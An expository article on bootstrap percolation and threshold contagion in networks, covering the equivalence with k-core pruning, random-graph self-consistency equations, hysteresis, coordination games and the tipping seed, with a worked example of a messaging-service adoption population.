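# Bootstrap percolation, k-core pruning and sudden transitions in threshold contagion

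## Threshold rules, random networks and phase transitions

Bootstrap percolation models how a change spreads through a network in which each member changes only after several of its neighbours have. For example, each person in a large population might have four contacts, picked at random, and switch permanently to a new messaging service once two of them have switched. If 10 percent of the population use the service from the start, about 22 percent end up using it, but if 12 percent start with it, practically everyone does. These figures come from solving an equation that Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues derived for large random networks in *Bootstrap Percolation on Complex Networks* (2010). Biskup and Schonmann (2009) describe the same pattern on an infinite regular tree, a network that branches without ever closing a loop. The final share stays below one up to a critical density of initial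 members, and equals one above that density.

A closely related procedure, k-core pruning, repeatedly removes members with too few neighbours until only a well-connected core remains. Researchers have used such models to study magnetic materials, neural activity, fads, riots and the spread of new technologies.

A member of the network is a node, two linked nodes are neighbours, and a node's degree, d, is its number of links. An inactive node becomes active when at least r of its neighbours are active, where r is the activation threshold. Many papers write k for this threshold, which can be confused with the k of the k-core. Nodes that are active from the start are seeds, and the seed fraction, f, is their share of all nodes. The messaging example has d = 4, r = 2 and f = 0.10 or 0.12.

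*Bootstrap percolation on the random graph $G_{n,p}$* (Janson, Łuczak and colleagues, 2010) defines bootstrap percolation as a process in which every inactive node with at least r active neighbours becomes active, and active nodes stay active. This repeats until no inactive node has at least r active neighbours. A finite network always reaches this final state because the number of active nodes can only grow.

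### Counts, fractions and simple contagion

A count threshold is the same number for every node, regardless of how many neighbours it has. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) instead used a fractional threshold, where a node switches once at least a share φ of its neighbours has switched. He was modelling decisions, and argued that the more signals a person receives, the less each one matters.

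If every node has four neighbours, a threshold of two neighbours is the same rule as a threshold of half the neighbours. When degrees differ, well-connected nodes are the easiest to activate under the count rule but the hardest under the fraction rule. A node with 20 neighbours needs two of them to be active under the count rule and ten under the fraction rule. A node with one neighbour can never activate under the count rule unless it is a seed, but that neighbour is enough under the fraction rule.

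For a node with d neighbours, a fraction threshold φ is equivalent to a count threshold of φd, rounded up. This is a heterogeneous threshold, one that can differ from node to node, and Baxter and colleagues also formulate bootstrap percolation for arbitrary heterogeneous thresholds. The choice of rule strongly affects whether a small seed spreads. If every node needs two active neighbours, a single seed never spreads. Under a fraction rule, any node with no more than 1/φ neighbours switches as soon as one of them does. Watts called such nodes vulnerable, and where they form a large enough connected cluster, one seed can set off a cascade through a sizeable part of the network.

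In simple contagion, by contrast, a single contact can be enough to infect any node. In the usual model, nodes are either susceptible or infected, and each infected neighbour passes the infection on with a fixed probability per unit of time. If that probability is 10 percent a week, a node's weekly risk is 10 percent with one infected neighbour and 19 percent with two, so the second adds nearly as much risk as the first. Under a threshold of two, one infected neighbour poses no risk, but two always infect the node.

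If infected nodes stay infected, simple contagion eventually reaches every node that has a path to a seed. *On limitations of uniplex networks for modeling multiplex contagion* (2022) notes that threshold contagion, by contrast, may stop partway through a connected network. Janson and colleagues doubt that bootstrap percolation models ordinary infectious disease well. They cite Lewis Carroll's rule "What I tell you three times is true" in suggesting that it may suit rumours and beliefs better.

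### Why the order of updates does not matter

These definitions don't specify the order in which nodes activate. All eligible nodes could activate together in rounds, or one at a time in random order, as in Watts's model. If active nodes never switch back, the final state is the same either way.

The final state does not depend on the order in which nodes activate. To prove this, run the process twice from the same seeds in different orders, and suppose the first run activates some node that the second never does. Take the earliest such node in the first run. It had at least r active neighbours when it activated, and all of them are also active at the end of the second run, since this node was the earliest exception. The second run therefore ended with an inactive node that had at least r active neighbours, which is impossible because the process stops only when no such node remains. So the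 second run activates every node the first does. The same argument with the runs exchanged shows that the two final states are identical. The proof does not require equal thresholds, so it also covers fraction rules.

If nodes can revert, the final state can depend on the order in which they update. Take two linked nodes, one on and one off, and let each copy the other's current state whenever it updates. Both end up off if the "on" node updates first, and both end up on if the "off" node does. If they update together, they swap states forever. Under a literal reading of Watts's decision rule, a node would also choose "off" when too few neighbours are on, but in his dynamics a node that has switched on stays on.

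The order of updates can also matter when the update rule is stochastic. *Nonlinearity + Networks* (2019) points out that simultaneous and one-at-a-time versions of ostensibly the same model can then behave in drastically different ways. The order stops mattering if all the randomness can be moved into thresholds drawn beforehand. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) shows this for agents built on large language models that decide, at each new exposure, whether to share an item. An agent that says yes with some independent probability each time is equivalent to one that drew a hidden threshold once and kept it. Once the thresholds are fixed, the proof above applies, so updating in rounds or from a queue gives the same distribution of final states.

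The order in which nodes update does affect the time course. A process that takes five rounds when all nodes update together may take thousands of steps when they update one at a time, and different nodes will be active halfway through.

### Random networks

The final state of a network depends on how its nodes are linked, and usually no formula gives it for an arbitrary network, so theorists start with random networks. The simplest is the Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes has a link with the same small probability p, independently of all other pairs. With n nodes, the mean degree, c, is close to pn. In a large graph, the degrees follow the Poisson distribution, so the share of nodes with exactly d neighbours is $e^{-c}c^{d}/d!$.

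At a mean degree of four, about 9 percent of nodes have fewer than two neighbours. When r = 2, these nodes stay inactive unless they are seeds, so even a very large spread leaves some nodes inactive.

Because the order of activation doesn't affect the final set of active nodes, mathematicians can choose whichever order makes the calculation easy. Janson and colleagues process active nodes one at a time. Each gives a mark to all its neighbours, an inactive node activates on its r-th mark, and the process stops when every active node has been processed. They also leave the links undetermined until they need them. The number of marks on an inactive node after t nodes have been processed then has the same distribution as the number of heads in t tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. *Majority bootstrap percolation on the random graph G(n,p)* (2015) uses a similar device for nodes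 that activate when more than half of their neighbours are active.

Many real networks have degrees far more unequal than the Poisson distribution allows. The random graph with given degrees, or configuration model, allows any mix of degrees. *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build one. Each node gets as many loose link-ends ("stubs") as its degree, and randomly chosen stubs are joined in pairs until none is left. A few pairs may join a node to itself or duplicate a link, and rewiring can remove these. The messaging population is the special case where every node has four stubs.

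When stubs are paired at random, the node at the end of a randomly chosen link tends to have more neighbours than the average node, because a node with ten stubs is ten times as likely to be there as a node with one. In an Erdős–Rényi graph of mean degree four, such a node has five neighbours on average.

Both kinds of random graph have few short loops, as long as the degrees are not too unequal. A node's neighbours are scattered across the network, so in a large network they are very unlikely to be neighbours of each other. The network around any given node therefore looks like a tree. Influence reaches the node along separate branches, so theorists can treat the branches as independent and multiply probabilities. In a network with many loops, different branches can lead back to the same node, and Li and colleagues note that the equations then no longer hold. Friendship networks have many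 loops, since two friends of one person often know each other. Watts conceded that random graphs are not very realistic models of most real networks, and used them as a tractable first approximation.

How far a change can spread also depends on whether the network has a giant component, a connected cluster that holds a fixed share of the nodes however large the network is. Erdős–Rényi graphs have a giant component only when the mean degree exceeds one. Below that, the largest cluster grows only as the logarithm of the number of nodes.

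Its size follows from one observation. Let S be the share of nodes in the giant component. A node lies outside it exactly when none of its neighbours belongs to it, and for a Poisson number of neighbours with mean c this has probability $e^{-cS}$. Hence

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}.$$

For c up to 1, the only solution is S = 0. The giant component holds about 18 percent of the nodes at c = 1.1, 58 percent at c = 1.5, and 80 percent at c = 2.

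### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

A phase transition is a change in the overall behaviour of a large system at a particular value of a parameter. The giant component appears through a continuous transition, in which its size grows from zero at c = 1 without jumping as c rises.

Ordinary percolation is the general form of this problem. Li and colleagues introduce it with a porous stone under water. Each pair of adjacent pores has an open passage with probability p, and the question is whether the water can reach the core. On a network, the equivalent is to keep each link with probability p, delete the others, and look for a giant component in what remains. (Another version deletes nodes.)

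In the messaging population, a node reached along a surviving link has three other links, and on average 3p of them survive. If 3p is less than one, paths of surviving links soon end, so the critical value of p is one third. Above that value, the size of the giant component rises steeply but continuously from zero. It holds about 8 percent of the nodes at p = 0.34, 18 percent at 0.35 and 85 percent at 0.5.

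The threshold rule on the same network leaves a gap in the possible final active shares. Seeding 10 percent of the nodes produces a final active share of 22 percent, and seeding 11 percent produces 30 percent. At 12 percent, all but a vanishing share of the network activates. No seed fraction gives a final share of one half or three quarters. This is a discontinuous transition, and the seed fraction at which it happens is called the tipping seed. Physicists call the jump hybrid because the outcome becomes increasingly sensitive to added seeds as the seed fraction approaches the tipping seed from below. The jump is strictly a property of infinitely large networks. In a finite network, repeated trials near the tipping seed sometimes end with a low active share and sometimes with a high one.

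The same threshold process can show both a continuous and a discontinuous transition. Baxter and colleagues tracked the share of active nodes and the size of the largest connected cluster of active nodes as the seed fraction rose. At a first critical seed fraction, a giant active cluster appears continuously, much as in ordinary percolation, while the total active share shows no break. At a higher seed fraction, both quantities jump. The researchers found only the continuous transition when the threshold is one, since the jump requires nodes that need more than one active neighbour to activate.

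### Where the models came from

The first models of this kind concerned magnets. Pollak and Riess published one in 1975, and Chalupa, Leath and Reich introduced bootstrap percolation in 1979. Adler and Lev summarise the physical idea in *Bootstrap Percolation*. Magnetic atoms occupy the sites of a crystal at random, and an atom takes part in the magnetic order only if enough of its neighbouring sites also hold magnetic atoms. An atom that drops out may leave its neighbours without enough support, and they then drop out too.

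Sociologists arrived at similar rules while studying social influence and group cohesion. Mark Granovetter proposed a threshold model of social influence for a population in which everyone can observe everyone else. Watts's model modifies it by restricting each person's view to their network neighbours. Seidman (1983), in *Network structure and minimum degree*, sought to measure how cohesive a social group is. The usual measure, density, is the share of possible links that exist, and it had well-known deficiencies. Seidman proposed using the minimum degree within a group instead, which yields a series of increasingly cohesive subgraphs called k-cores. Every node in the k-core has at least k neighbours who also belong to it.

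The term "bootstrap percolation" has two meanings. In the early physics papers, which grew out of work on magnetism, it means pruning. Adler and Lev define it as occupying sites at random, then repeatedly removing every occupied site with fewer than m occupied neighbours. With m = 1 this removes only isolated sites, and with m = 2 it also removes dangling ends. *Abelian Cascade Dynamics in Bootstrap Percolation* uses the term in the same sense, and calls the pruning "Abelian" because the final stable state does not depend on the order in which sites are removed. Janson et al. and Baxter et al. use "bootstrap percolation" for activation that spreads from seeds. The two usages are compatible, since removal also spreads by a threshold rule, but m is the number of occupied neighbours a site needs to stay, while r is the number of active neighbours a node needs to become active.

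## Why spreading by threshold and pruning to a core are the same process

A subtraction connects the two numbers. Take a node with d neighbours that activates once r of them are active. While it is inactive, at most r − 1 of its neighbours are active, so at least d − r + 1 are inactive. Write

$$k = d - r + 1.$$

The node then stays inactive exactly as long as k or more of its neighbours do. In the messaging population, where d = 4 and r = 2, a person stays inactive as long as at least three of their four contacts do.

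Threshold spreading is equivalent to a pruning process that first deletes the seeds, then repeatedly deletes any node with fewer than k = d − r + 1 neighbours left. Here d is the node's degree in the original network, counting its links to seeds, and r is the number of active neighbours it needs to activate. If a of its neighbours are active, d − a are inactive. The node activates when a ≥ r, which is equivalent to the pruning condition d − a < d − r + 1. Both processes start from the seeds and apply the same test, so after every round the deleted nodes are exactly the active ones.

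The nodes left at the end form a core, in which every node has at least k neighbours that are also in the core. It is the largest set of non-seeds with this property. Pruning cannot remove any node from such a set, because the first one removed would still have had at least k neighbours in the set. The final core therefore contains every such set. The nodes that never activate are the core of the graph that remains after deleting the seeds.

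The proof works for any finite network, with or without loops, and r can differ from node to node. If a node's r is zero or less, its k exceeds its degree d, so it drops out at once. If r is greater than d, k is zero or less, so the node never drops out unless it is a seed.

### An example with eight nodes

The network below has ten links. Nodes A and B are seeds, and every other node has r = 2, so its k is d − 1.

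| Node | Neighbours | d | k | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | C, F | 2 | – | seed |
| B | C, D | 2 | – | seed |
| C | A, B, D | 3 | 2 | activates in round 1 |
| D | B, C, E | 3 | 2 | activates in round 2 |
| E | D, F, G | 3 | 2 | stays inactive |
| F | A, E, G | 3 | 2 | stays inactive |
| G | E, F, H | 3 | 2 | stays inactive |
| H | G | 1 | 0 | stays inactive |

In the spreading process, C activates first because it has two active neighbours, A and B. D initially had only B as an active neighbour, but now also has C, so it activates in the next round. E then has one active neighbour (D), F has one (A), and G and H have none, so the process stops with four nodes active.

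Pruning starts from the same network with A and B deleted. C then has only D left, one neighbour fewer than it needs, so C is removed. That leaves D with only E, so D is removed too. E, F and G are still connected to one another, so each has two neighbours, and H needs none. Pruning stops with E, F, G and H, the same four nodes that the spreading did not reach.

If F is a third seed, the whole triangle becomes active. E activates because its neighbors D and F are active, then G activates because E and F are active, and only H stays inactive.

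### Unequal degrees, fractions and loops

Node H shows why it matters that k depends on degree. The ordinary 2-core of the non-seeds is the triangle E, F, G, which excludes H because H has only one neighbour. But H can never activate under the threshold rule, so the matching core must include it.

On a network with unequal degrees, a uniform r corresponds to a k that rises with degree. With r = 2, a node with 20 neighbours stays inactive only while at least 19 of them are inactive. Ordinary k-core pruning, with a uniform k, corresponds to a threshold that rises with degree. With k = 3, a node with 20 neighbours is pruned only after losing 18 of them, a node with four is pruned after losing two, and a node with two is pruned immediately. Well-connected nodes are therefore the easiest to activate in ordinary bootstrap percolation and the hardest to prune in the ordinary k-core. When degrees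 are very unequal, a theorem about one process with a uniform r or k does not automatically apply to the other with a single matching value.

The mapping also covers Watts's fraction rule, under which a node stays inactive while more than a fraction 1 − φ of its neighbours are inactive. If φ = 0.3, a node with ten neighbours stays inactive while at least eight of them are inactive and activates once three are active.

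If every node has the same degree, a uniform r gives a uniform k. For example, if every node has three neighbours and r = 2, then k = 2. Any node left inactive has at least two inactive neighbours, so a walk along inactive nodes can always continue without turning straight back. In a finite network the walk must eventually revisit a node, so the inactive nodes contain a loop. A loop of non-seeds can never activate, because each node on it has only one neighbour besides the two next to it on the loop. The whole network therefore activates exactly when the seeds include at least one node from every loop.

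### Using one process to solve the other

The equivalence is useful because a result about cores also gives a result about spreading. Janson (2008), in *On percolation in random graphs with given vertex degrees*, used it to give a shorter proof of Balogh and Pittel's earlier results on bootstrap percolation in random graphs where every node has the same degree d. If each node is a seed with probability f and the activation threshold is r, the final inactive set is the (d − r + 1)-core of the graph that remains after the seeds are removed.

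To find the size of that core, he replaced each deleted node of degree d with d nodes of degree one. The result is another random graph with given degrees, for which the size of the core was already known. If k is at least two, the new nodes cannot belong to the core, so adding them does not change its size.

For the messaging population, Janson's theorem gives a tipping seed of exactly one ninth, or 11.1 percent. Just below that value, the 3-core of the non-seeds contains about 66 percent of the population, and these people don't switch. Just above it, the 3-core disappears, so the active share jumps from about 34 percent to practically 100 percent.

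With three neighbours and r = 2, the theorem gives a critical seed fraction of one half, but the active share reaches 100 percent without a jump. This is because the relevant core is the 2-core, whose share of the nodes falls continuously to zero as the seed fraction rises. Even above one half, the theorem guarantees only that all but a vanishing share of the nodes activate. A random graph of this kind usually has a few short loops, and random seeds may miss one, leaving its nodes inactive.

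*Equivalence of several generalized percolation models on networks* (Miller, 2015) states the mapping for thresholds that vary from node to node. It illustrates the mapping on a well-known friendship network from a karate club, pruning the network to its 4-core while running a threshold contagion with r = d − 3 alongside. Club members with fewer than four friends have thresholds of zero or less, so they start the contagion without any seeds. At each step, the members who are pruned are the same ones who activate in the contagion. Miller credits the equivalence to a 1988 paper by Joan Adler and Amnon Aharony.

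He also treated a form of simple contagion as a threshold process by drawing the thresholds beforehand. If each infected neighbour gets one chance to infect a node and succeeds with probability p, the node's threshold is r with probability $p(1-p)^{r-1}$. If p is one half, half the nodes have a threshold of one, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. With these thresholds fixed, the nodes that escape infection are again a core.

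Di Muro, Valdez and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into bootstrap percolation*, derived the equivalence for large random networks with any distribution of degrees and thresholds. They took the equations for the surviving share in k-core pruning, replaced each node's k with d − r + 1, and obtained the equations for bootstrap percolation. If a fraction f of the nodes are seeds, the final active share is one minus the share that survives pruning after a fraction f is deleted. They considered this the first mathematical proof at that level of generality. The step-by-step argument above is more elementary and also covers individual networks, but their derivation confirms that the equations physicists had developed separately for the two processes agree. Simulations on networks of a million nodes closely matched the equations.

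Conventions differ between papers, so it is easy to be off by one. *Colouring random subgraphs* (2023) restates a question about cores as one about bootstrap percolation. It sets each node's activation threshold at its degree minus t and uses "t-core" for the nodes that never activate. In the terminology used here, those nodes form the (t + 1)-core.

### One rule with two final states

However, *Heterogeneous-k-core versus Bootstrap Percolation on Complex Networks* (Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues, 2010) states that the two processes "do not map onto each other".

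The mapping matches the active nodes of one process with the deleted nodes of the other and changes the threshold from r to d − r + 1. Baxter and colleagues instead compared active nodes with surviving nodes and kept the threshold the same. In both of their processes, an ordinary node needs r active neighbours to be active. One process starts with only the seeds active and lets activity grow, while the other starts with every node active and switches off those that lack support. These generally end with different sets of active nodes, so their claim and the mapping are both correct. Miller resolved the conflict by pointing out that the active nodes of one process correspond to the deleted nodes of the other, but the change of threshold is just as important.

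In the eight-node network, the final state depends on which nodes start active. A and B are permanently active, and every other node is active exactly when at least two of its neighbours are. Growth from the seeds A and B ends with A, B, C and D active. If all eight nodes start active, H switches off because it has only one neighbour, and the other seven stay on. Both outcomes are self-consistent, meaning that applying the rule again changes no node.

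The two processes give different results for E, F and G. After growth from seeds, E has one active neighbour (D) and F has one (A). E and F are also neighbours, so each would have the two active neighbours it needs if the other were active. Neither can activate first, so growth leaves both inactive. Pruning starts with every node active, so E and F keep each other on, and together they keep G on. Baxter and colleagues identified groups like E and F, in which every node is one active neighbour short of its threshold, as the source of the difference between the two processes.

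Growth ends at the smallest self-consistent active set, and pruning from full activity ends at the largest. Any self-consistent set contains the seeds, so it also contains every node the seeds activate, every node those activate, and so on until growth stops. Every non-seed in a self-consistent set also has at least r active neighbours within the set, so no member can be the first to switch off, and the whole set survives pruning.

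The difference also appears in the equations for large random networks, which consider whether a node reached by following a link is active. During growth, the node needs r active neighbours besides the one at the other end of the link. During pruning, it needs only r − 1 others, because the node at the other end is still active and counts as support. When an equation has several solutions, growth ends at the smallest and pruning at the largest.

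### Hysteresis

If nodes can switch off again when they lose support, a gap between the smallest and the largest set produces hysteresis, in which the state depends on past as well as present conditions. In the eight-node network, forcing F on for a while from the state with four active nodes activates E, then G. When F is released, it stays on because it has three active neighbours, A, E and G. The temporary push has permanently moved the network from four active nodes to seven, although the seeds and the rule have not changed.

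Baxter and colleagues traced the equivalent loop in large networks by slowly raising the share of permanently active nodes to 100 percent and then lowering it again. One of their examples is an Erdős–Rényi graph with a mean degree of five and r = 3, from which they had removed some nodes at random. Their equations also cover the intact graph. With 10 percent of its nodes permanently active, growth stops at 12 percent active and pruning from full activity stops at 87 percent. When the permanently active share rises to 13.7 percent, the total active share jumps from about 26 to 78 percent. The total does not jump on the way down, and when no permanently active nodes are left, about 85 percent of the nodes are still active and form the ordinary 3-core of the graph.

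Removing more nodes changes which branch jumps. Baxter and colleagues found that when 39 percent of the nodes are removed, the active share rises smoothly but collapses suddenly. In their phase diagrams, the two branches never both jump at the same level of damage.

The gap is even wider in the messaging population, where establishing the service takes 11.1 percent of the population and getting rid of it takes 66.7 percent. Once everyone uses the service, each person has four contacts on it and needs only two to stay, so nobody leaves even if the original enthusiasts lose their special commitment. To undo the switch, some people have to quit for good. The rest then leave once three of their four contacts have left. This is another threshold process, now with r = 3, so Janson's theorem applies again. If a random half of the population quits, about a quarter still uses the service when the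 process ends. The last substantial group of users disappears only when two thirds of the population have quit of their own accord.

### Giant components do not add up

The active nodes and the core of inactive nodes together make up the whole network, but their giant components do not always. In a random graph with three neighbours per node and r = 2, seeding 10 percent of the nodes leaves 13 percent active, in clusters too small to form a giant component. The other 87 percent form the core, and practically all of them are in one giant component. With 30 percent as seeds, the active nodes and the core each have a giant component. Di Muro and colleagues point out that the giant component of surviving nodes in the matching core is the giant component of *inactive* nodes in bootstrap percolation, not the complement of the giant active component.

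They also found an error in how Baxter and colleagues calculated the giant component of active nodes, both in their original paper on bootstrap percolation and in the later comparison with the k-core. Suppose X is a seed, and its neighbour Y has one other active neighbour. With r = 2, Y needs X in order to activate, and the two then belong to the same active cluster. The original calculation followed the link from X to Y and counted Y as active only if it had two active neighbours besides X, so it missed this connection and underestimated the giant component.

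The stricter count is correct for deciding whether X itself activates, because a neighbour that needs X to be active first cannot help activate X. The equations for the total active share in the earlier papers were therefore correct, and so are the figures that follow from them. The extra links are needed only to determine which active nodes are connected.

Di Muro and colleagues corrected the calculation by using two probabilities. One is the chance that a link leads to the giant component through a node that is active independently of the node at the near end. The other is the chance that it leads there through a node that is exactly one active neighbour short and activates because of the node at the near end. On the graph with three neighbours per node and r = 2, the correction lowers the seed fraction at which the giant active component appears from one quarter to one eighth. The total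 share of active nodes at that point falls from about 44 percent to 17 percent. Their simulations agreed with the corrected seed fraction.

### Thresholds as best responses

Economists arrive at the same structures by assuming that each person makes the best choice given what their neighbours do. *Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks*, by Bhawalkar, Kleinberg and colleagues, models the choice of whether to stay engaged in an activity such as posting on a social network. The payoff from staying is the number of engaged neighbours minus k, and the payoff from dropping out is zero. A person therefore stays if at least k neighbours do.

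A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. In this game, everyone who stays must have at least k engaged neighbours, and everyone who has dropped out must have fewer. A person with exactly k is indifferent, and the model counts them as staying. The k-core is the equilibrium that contains all the others. Everyone dropping out is also an equilibrium, since nobody wants to be the only one engaged.

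Bhawalkar and colleagues illustrate the game with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. People sit reading, each with a 60-watt lamp, and each needs 100 watts to read. A neighbour's lamp gives half as much light as one's own, so a person has 120 watts with a lit lamp on either side but only 90 with one lit neighbour. In a circle, everybody can read as long as all the lamps are on. In a line, the two people at the ends cannot read, so they switch off their lamps, then their neighbours do the same, until the whole line is dark. Here k and d are both two for everyone away from the ends, so darkness spreads with r = 1. The circle would also go dark if one person switched off for good.

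Bhawalkar and colleagues cite arguments that people will coordinate on the largest equilibrium because it is the best for everybody. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) instead considers people who start out inactive and respond only to what their neighbours are currently doing. They end up in the smallest equilibrium, which is the worst possible failure to coordinate. The paper also describes this equilibrium through a core with complementary thresholds. The largest equilibrium seems a reasonable prediction for an established service that is losing users, and the smallest for a new one that has to win them, unless people can coordinate in advance.

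There may be many equilibria between the one reached by growth and the one reached by pruning. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) studied coordination games on random networks with thresholds that vary from person to person. When the thresholds vary only a little, there is generally a continuous band of equilibria, from no activity up to some intermediate share of people active, and a separate equilibrium in which everyone is active. A population with a more complicated history than pure growth or pruning can settle at an equilibrium between the two ends.

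*Contagion* (Morris, 2000) analyses the fraction version of the game, in which an action is worth taking if at least a share q of one's neighbours take it. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside the group. An equilibrium divides the population into a q-cohesive group that takes the action and a (1 − q)-cohesive group that does not. Each group is in effect a core, because its members have enough neighbours inside it to keep their choice whatever the other group does.

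Cohesive groups also determine whether an action can spread from a finite group to an infinite population. On a square grid where each person has four neighbours, everyone on one side of a straight line forms a cohesive group. People along its edge have three quarters of their neighbours inside it, and the others have all of them. If q is above one quarter, one adopting neighbour is not enough to make someone switch, so a group that starts with no adopters never gains any. Any finite set of initial adopters leaves at least one such group with none, so the action cannot spread to the whole population. For people arranged in a line, the corresponding limit is one half.

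No network has a limit above one half. Morris proved this by counting the links between adopters and non-adopters. If q is above one half, each new adopter has more links to existing adopters than to everyone else, so each adoption reduces the count. A finite initial group starts with finitely many such links, so the spread must stop after finitely many adoptions. Morris's players can also switch back, and in some cases they alternate forever between the two actions. He showed that making adoption irreversible leaves the limit unchanged, although reaching everyone may take a larger initial group when choices are reversible.

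Bhawalkar and colleagues studied how to prevent a collapse by letting a planner "anchor" a limited number of people, who then stay engaged whatever their friends do. In Schelling's line, anchoring the two people at the ends by giving each an extra lamp keeps everyone reading. Withdrawal is the change that spreads, so anchored people are nodes that never activate, and the planner must choose them so that as few others as possible withdraw.

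For k = 2, this is easy. The 2-core survives without help, and the rest of the network consists of trees, some attached to the core. Anchoring one person in an attached tree saves the whole path from that person to the core, so a fast algorithm can find the best positions by looking for the longest paths. For k of three or more, it is NP-hard even to tell whether a given number of anchors could save a fixed share of the network or only a small group proportional to the number of anchors. No efficient method therefore exists for all networks unless P equals NP.

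## The equation that locates the jump

The figures quoted so far for the messaging population, including the tipping seed of one ninth, come from one equation with one unknown. The equation relies on a large random graph being tree-like around its nodes, and it assumes that the seeds are a random sample of the nodes.

### Following a link

Follow a random link from one end, node X, to the other end, node Y. Let Z be the probability that Y becomes active without any help from X. Y is a seed with probability f. If it is not a seed, it needs at least r active neighbours other than X. Each of those neighbours has to activate without help from Y, because Y is still inactive at that point, so each is active with the same probability Z. Hence

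$$Z = f + (1-f)\,A(Z),$$

where A(Z) is the probability that at least r of Y's other neighbours are active when each is active independently with probability Z. Physicists call this a self-consistency equation, because the unknown appears on both sides.

The condition "without help from X" prevents the equation from counting two nodes as active when each could activate only after the other. It also makes the neighbours independent. *Metastable behavior for bootstrap percolation on regular trees* (Biskup and Schonmann, 2009) shows that each neighbour of an inactive node evolves as if it were the root of a separate tree. Once the node activates, its neighbours can influence one another through it, but by then its own state can no longer change.

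If every node has d neighbours, Y has d − 1 besides X, and

$$A(Z) = \sum_{m=r}^{d-1}\binom{d-1}{m} Z^m (1-Z)^{d-1-m}.$$

The final active share, S, follows from Z. A node picked at random can draw on all d of its neighbours, so

$$S = f + (1-f)\sum_{m=r}^{d}\binom{d}{m} Z^m (1-Z)^{d-m}.$$

When nodes have different degrees, Baxter and colleagues average both sums over the degrees. The formula for S weights each degree by its share of the nodes, while the formula for Z weights it by its share of the link-ends, because a well-connected node is more likely to be at the end of a link.

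### Why the smallest solution is the outcome

In the messaging population, Y has three neighbours besides X and needs two of them. The chance that exactly two are active is 3Z²(1 − Z), and the chance that all three are is Z³. The equation becomes

$$Z = f + (1-f)(3Z^2 - 2Z^3).$$

With 10 percent of the population as seeds, the equation has three solutions: Z = 1/6, Z = 1/3 and Z = 1. Z = 1 is a solution for every seed fraction, because a node whose neighbours are all active is active too. The equation alone does not determine which solution the process reaches.

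Activating the nodes in rounds shows which solution the process reaches. Before the first round only the seeds are active, so Z starts at f = 0.100. Putting this value into the right-hand side gives 0.125, the chance after one round. Repeating the step gives 0.139, then 0.147, and the values keep rising towards 1/6.

The iterates can never pass 1/6. The right-hand side increases with Z, so a value below 1/6 gives a result below 1/6. The starting value f is below every solution, because each solution equals f plus a positive term. The sequence therefore rises to the smallest solution and stops there.

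The same argument applies to pruning, but with a probability that falls instead of rising. Let x = 1 − Z be the probability that a link leads to a node that stays inactive as long as the node at the near end is inactive. Before pruning, x is one. It then falls until it reaches the largest solution for x, which corresponds to the smallest solution for Z.

The middle solution, 1/3, is the tipping point. If an outside event activated enough extra people to lift Z above 1/3, activation would spread until everyone was active. Adding seeds brings the two lower solutions closer together. When seeds make up 11 percent of the population, these solutions are 0.224 and 0.276.

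### The messaging population solved by hand

The equation is easier to solve for x than for Z. A link leads to an inactive node if that node is not a seed and at most one of its three other neighbours is active, so

$$x = (1-f)(3x^2 - 2x^3).$$

This is also the equation for the 3-core of the non-seeds, since at most one active neighbour out of three means at least two inactive ones. One solution is x = 0, where everyone is active. Dividing by x leaves a quadratic equation, whose larger solution is

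$$x = \frac{3 + \sqrt{9 - 8/(1-f)}}{4}.$$

A person picked at random stays inactive if they are not a seed and at most one of their four neighbours is active. The final active share is therefore

$$S = 1 - (1-f)(4x^3 - 3x^4).$$

For f = 0.10, the expression under the square root is 1/9, so x = 5/6 and S = 21.9 percent. Other seed fractions give the following results.

| Seed fraction | x | Final active share |
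| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.940 | 6.9% |
| 8% | 0.888 | 13.9% |
| 10% | 0.833 | 21.9% |
| 11% | 0.776 | 30.4% |
| 11.1% | 0.758 | 33.1% |
| exactly 1/9 | 0.750 | 34.4% |
| anything above 1/9 | 0 | 100% |

The square root is real only if 8/(1 − f) is at most 9, which means that f is at most 1/9. Above that value, x = 0 is the only solution, so the share of active nodes jumps from 11/32, or 34.4 percent, to 100 percent. The share climbs so steeply just before the jump that even the difference between f = 11.1 percent and f = 1/9 is visible in the table.

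Janson gives a formula for the tipping seed that covers any common degree d and threshold r. In the notation used here it is

$$f_c = 1 - \min_{0<x\le 1} \frac{x}{P(\text{at most } r-1 \text{ of } d-1 \text{ neighbours are active})},$$

where each neighbour is active with probability 1 − x. With five neighbours instead of four, the tipping seed is 5.1 percent for r = 2 and 27.5 percent for r = 3.

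In a finite network, the seed needed to tip the network varies slightly from trial to trial. Suppose someone activates nodes one at a time, in random order, until the whole network has tipped. Janson reports that the number needed is close to f<sub>c</sub>n, with random variation of the order of √n. In a population of one million, √n is one thousand people, so the seed fraction needed would vary between trials by something like a tenth of a percentage point.

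### Where two solutions meet

A graph of the equation shows why the solution disappears abruptly. Plotting the right-hand side against Z gives a curve, and the solutions are the points where this curve meets the diagonal line on which the two sides are equal.

The curve starts at height f and is almost flat at first, because when few nodes are active, the chance that a node has two active neighbours is small and grows only as Z². The curve then steepens, because a node that gains an active neighbour is more likely to have one already. It flattens again near the top, where almost every node is already active. This S-shape lets the curve cross the diagonal more than once.

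Adding seeds lifts the curve. The two lower crossings move towards each other until the curve only touches the diagonal at one point, where it has the same slope as the diagonal. The tipping seed therefore satisfies two conditions at once:

$$Z = f + (1-f)A(Z), \qquad (1-f)A'(Z) = 1.$$

In the messaging population the slope is 6(1 − f)Z(1 − Z). At f = 1/9 and Z = 1/4, the slope equals 1 and both sides of the self-consistency equation equal 1/4. The slope is the average number of further activations that an extra activation leads to, so at this point each one leads to one more on average.

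Slightly more seeds lift the curve clear of the diagonal, so the process doesn't stop before Z = 1. It slows down in the narrow gap between the curve and the diagonal, where the two solutions used to be, then speeds up again. With 12 percent of the population as seeds, the gap is narrowest at Z = 0.254, where one round of activation raises Z by only 0.7 percentage points.

### The square-root law

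The same picture explains why the active share climbs so steeply just before the jump. Let Z<sub>c</sub> be the value of Z at the point of contact. Close to that point the curve looks like a parabola resting on the diagonal, and removing a few seeds lowers it slightly. The height of the curve above the diagonal is then approximately

$$a\,(f - f_c) + b\,(Z - Z_c)^2,$$

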